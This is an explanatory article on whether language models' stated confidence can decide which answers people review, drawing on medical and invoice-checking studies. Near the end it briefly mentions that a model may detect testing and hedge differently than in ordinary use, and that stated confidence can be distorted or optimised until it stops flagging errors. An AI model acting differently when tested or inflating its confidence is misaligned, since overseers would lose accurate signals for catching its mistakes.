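Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, measured how much review stated confidence can save. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of drugs, it decided whether a new line of therapy had begun, and it gave a score from 0 to 10 for how likely a clinician was to agree. Clinicians had already made the same decisions, so the researchers could simulate reviewing the patients in different orders. They counted the reviews needed before at most 5% of the patients still had an uncorrected error:

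| Order of review | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 82% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62% |
| Weakest record on similar decisions first | 45% |
| Only patients with errors (ideal) | 30% |

The third method ignores the model's scores and uses how clinicians have ruled on similar decisions so far.

Using stated confidence to decide which patients to check saved about 20 reviews per 100 patients, even though 96% of the scores were 8 or higher. Part of that saving may have come from the length of patients' histories. The researchers multiplied each patient's scores together, so patients with long histories ended up with low combined scores, and long histories also offer more chances for an error. Sorting patients by the number of treatment changes might have worked nearly as well, but the study didn't try it.

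With a strict error limit, there may be no confidence threshold above which a model's answers can be accepted unchecked. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open vision models on 1,206 brain scan images from patients treated for a brain tumour, asking whether each image showed a tumour or gross abnormality. Even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results, they found none that kept any model's error rate to 5% or less. With a 10% limit, 24% of Gemma 4 12B's answers could be accepted, and no more than 2.5% of any other model's. Some of the errors are debatable, because the reference labels came from outlines of abnormal tissue, not from a doctor's reading of each image. But the four models that the researchers retested on clearer cases still had no threshold that met the 5% limit.

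Gemma's confidence depended mostly on which answer it gave. Across these patients and a group of healthy volunteers, it averaged 97% on its "yes" answers and about 90% on its "no" answers, whether they were right or wrong. With a 20% error limit, accepting every "yes" covered 52% of the patients' images, while the best confidence threshold covered 48%.

### Letting the model decide what to withhold

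A company could instead tell the model what errors cost and let it withhold doubtful answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this in January 2026 with ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *λ* points, and an abstention scored 0. A model that trusts its own confidence *c* should answer only when

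$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, at least 99%. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, but the models kept answering almost every question. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

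The researchers also applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. These are results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points divided by 1 + *λ*:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score, model decides | Score, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
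| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The outside threshold helped every model, but all ten still scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The threshold didn't work properly because stated confidence was too high: an answer stated at 95% passes a 91% threshold even if such answers are usually wrong. The test also used only 128 questions per penalty and included none of the largest models.

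Models may respond better when the prompt states the confidence threshold than when they have to work it out from a penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, although they didn't follow it exactly. Small models may not respond even to a stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing how bad an error would be.

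It is safer to have the model state its confidence and let the company's software apply the threshold. The company can then correct the scores and change the threshold when costs change.

### Referring cases to people in medicine

The largest field study of AI-assisted referral used a specialised image classifier, not a language model that states its confidence. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 463,094 women screened for breast cancer in Germany from 2021 to 2023. The software labelled some scans as normal and alerted radiologists when they had judged a scan normal but it had rated the scan suspicious. Radiologists using it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than those working without it. Radiologists chose whether to use it, so the two groups of women may have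 differed. *PRAIM*, a summary by Vara, which supplied the software, reports that radiologists spent 43% less time on scans labelled normal. The study supports sorting cases by a well-tested score, but it provides little evidence about a percentage that a chatbot writes.

Evidence on language models is thinner. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked details that a model had extracted from clinical trial documents. They confirmed 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and all 24 in a random sample of the others. This is consistent with low confidence signaling errors, but even if the two were unrelated, all five unconfirmed items would fall in the low-confidence group about 9% of the time.

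Telling people that a model has withheld its answer can change their decisions. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers took a set of mostly wrong AI predictions and either showed them to the clinicians or replaced them with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians got these diagnoses right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw the predictions, and 64% when they saw the message.

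Hiding the predictions recovered most of the lost accuracy. But compared with having no AI, missed diagnoses rose by 18% and missed treatments by 35%, while unnecessary diagnoses and treatments fell. Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers chose by hand which predictions to hide, so the experiment tests how people respond when the AI refers a case to them, not how well confidence selects the cases to refer.

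Referred cases also tend to be hard for people. Konuk and colleagues found that people, like AI, made errors more often on the cases where the AI was least certain. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its clerk will read every smudged total correctly. If nobody can read the digit on the scan, the clerk needs to call the supplier.

### Checking the signal before relying on it

The most direct check is the test with blurred invoices, provided the blur is bad enough to cause errors. In the video study, heavy image compression raised the error rate by less than one percentage point, so there was no reason for a model's stated confidence to fall. The company should check whether the error rate among accepted answers stays within its limit. It should also send a few requests with the scan missing or blank. If the model gives a total for one of these with 90% confidence, any threshold below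 90% will let that answer through.

Some problems are easier to catch before the input reaches the model. Neither stated confidence nor token probability gave much warning on near-dark images, so Ferdous recommends testing image quality separately. For scans, ordinary software can measure brightness and sharpness.

The same idea applies to unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Classifiers using the models' internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.97, while classifiers using only output confidence reached 0.54 to 0.67. An 8-billion-parameter model could release 75% of its correct answers within the study's error limits when wrong answers and unanswerable questions had separate thresholds, but only 31% with a single confidence threshold.

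Comparing stated confidence with another signal shows whether the number is worth using at all. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, did this with a 2-billion-parameter model that answered 81% of about 10,700 questions correctly. Nearly all of the questions were about short passages of text. The table shows how many answers each signal could accept while meeting an accuracy target:

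| Signal | ECE | Accepted at 90% accuracy | Accepted at 95% accuracy | Accepted at 95%, new question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 72% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Probe trained on graded answers | 0.22 | 86% | 62% | 21% |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the three but was useless as a filter, because the model used only eight values and many wrong answers shared the highest ones. The probe's scores were too low, but rescaling them cut its ECE to 0.006 without changing the ranking. Token probability worked well only when the researchers averaged it over the answer itself, which gave an AUROC of 0.80. Averaging it over the whole output, including formatting and explanation, lowered the AUROC to 0.64. Companies without access to token probabilities can instead compare stated confidence with agreement among repeated samples.

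As the last column shows, even a good signal can lose much of its value on new material, so a company should recalibrate for each task and type of input. A change in the mix of cases alone can make confident answers less reliable. In the brain scan study, 70% of the patients' images showed disease, and 17% of Gemma's confident "yes" answers were wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculate that 81% of those answers would have been wrong if only 10% of the images had shown disease.

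One way to recalibrate is to keep a record of corrections, as Oni and colleagues did. They estimated the chance that a decision was wrong as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{e + 4\pi}{n + 4}$$

where *n* is the number of similar decisions that clinicians had reviewed, *e* is the number they had overturned, and *π* is a starting estimate. Suppose the company first guesses that 20% of smudged totals are wrong, then checks six and finds four errors. The new estimate is (4 + 0.8) / 10, or 48%. In the myeloma study, confidence calculated this way had an ECE of 0.06, compared with 0.28 for the model's own scores.

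Asking the model for its evidence helps only if someone or something checks it. Oni and colleagues' prompt required a one-sentence reason citing support for each decision, and the scores still clustered near the top. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* added a score for explanation quality to the confidence of models that predicted intensive care outcomes. For any given model, this changed almost no decisions about which cases to refer, and the explanation scores had no clear relation to how useful physicians found the explanations.

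A better rule is to accept an answer only if its confidence is high and a separate check finds that the evidence supports it. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) uses this rule for diagnoses. For an invoice, the model could return the total with the part of the scan that contains it, so the clerk could quickly compare them. If a second model does the checking, the company should remove the first model's confidence from its input, since confident wording can sway AI judges.

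### When the number becomes a target

A signal that passes these checks can stop working once people optimise for it. Suppose the company tries several prompts with Model B and keeps the one that sends the fewest totals to the clerk. It would keep a prompt that makes B state 99% every time, and all ten wrong payments would go out. The company should instead test the prompts on invoices whose correct totals it knows, and compare the combined cost of reviews and errors.

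Training can have a similar effect even when nobody is aiming at confidence. In the four model families that Moon studied, models were more overconfident on multiple-choice questions right after preference training than at the stage before. The gap between the probability they gave their chosen option and their accuracy was 9 percentage points wider on average. Moon also trained one model to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, but adding a single line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. Any change to a prompt is therefore a reason to repeat the checks. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that people can also distort stated confidence deliberately, and that common defences largely fail.

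A model may also detect that it is being tested. A batch of artificially blurred invoices looks unlike ordinary work, so the model could hedge more carefully there than it does in daily use. It is unclear how much this affects stated confidence. To reduce the risk, the company can test with its everyday prompt and mix invoices with known totals into normal batches.

It should also audit some of the totals it would otherwise accept, as Alves and Vermeersch recommend. In the batch from the faulty scanner, 45 of the 85 accepted totals were wrong, so checking two at random would have a 78% chance of finding an error, and checking five would have a 98% chance. If those checks come out of the same 15 reviews, the clerk will find fewer errors in good batches. With two audits, the clerk has time for only 13 of Model B's 15 flagged totals and finds 8.7 of the ten errors on average.

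### The case for ignoring stated confidence

Some would argue that overseers should ignore stated confidence and verify the answers. Stated confidence is at best a weak guide to correctness, and Kumaran found that it can reflect a model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the answer's accuracy. It also tends to be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, where overseers need it most.

This view is right when checking is cheap. Suppose software can compare each total with the company's purchase order for one cent, and a wrong payment still costs $50. By the threshold formula, skipping the check is worthwhile only if a total has more than a 99.98% chance of being right. No stated confidence in these studies comes close to identifying such answers, so the company should check every invoice. The same applies to computer code with good automatic tests.

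Checking every case is harder when it takes an expert's time, as with patients' treatment histories, or when the truth emerges only months later, as with a forecast, so overseers need a way to choose which cases to check. In the myeloma simulation, choosing at random took 82 reviews per 100 patients, using stated confidence took 62, and using the record of past corrections, without the model's scores, took 45. A company starting a new task has no such record, so it could begin with stated confidence and random audits, then rely more on its own corrections as they accumulate.
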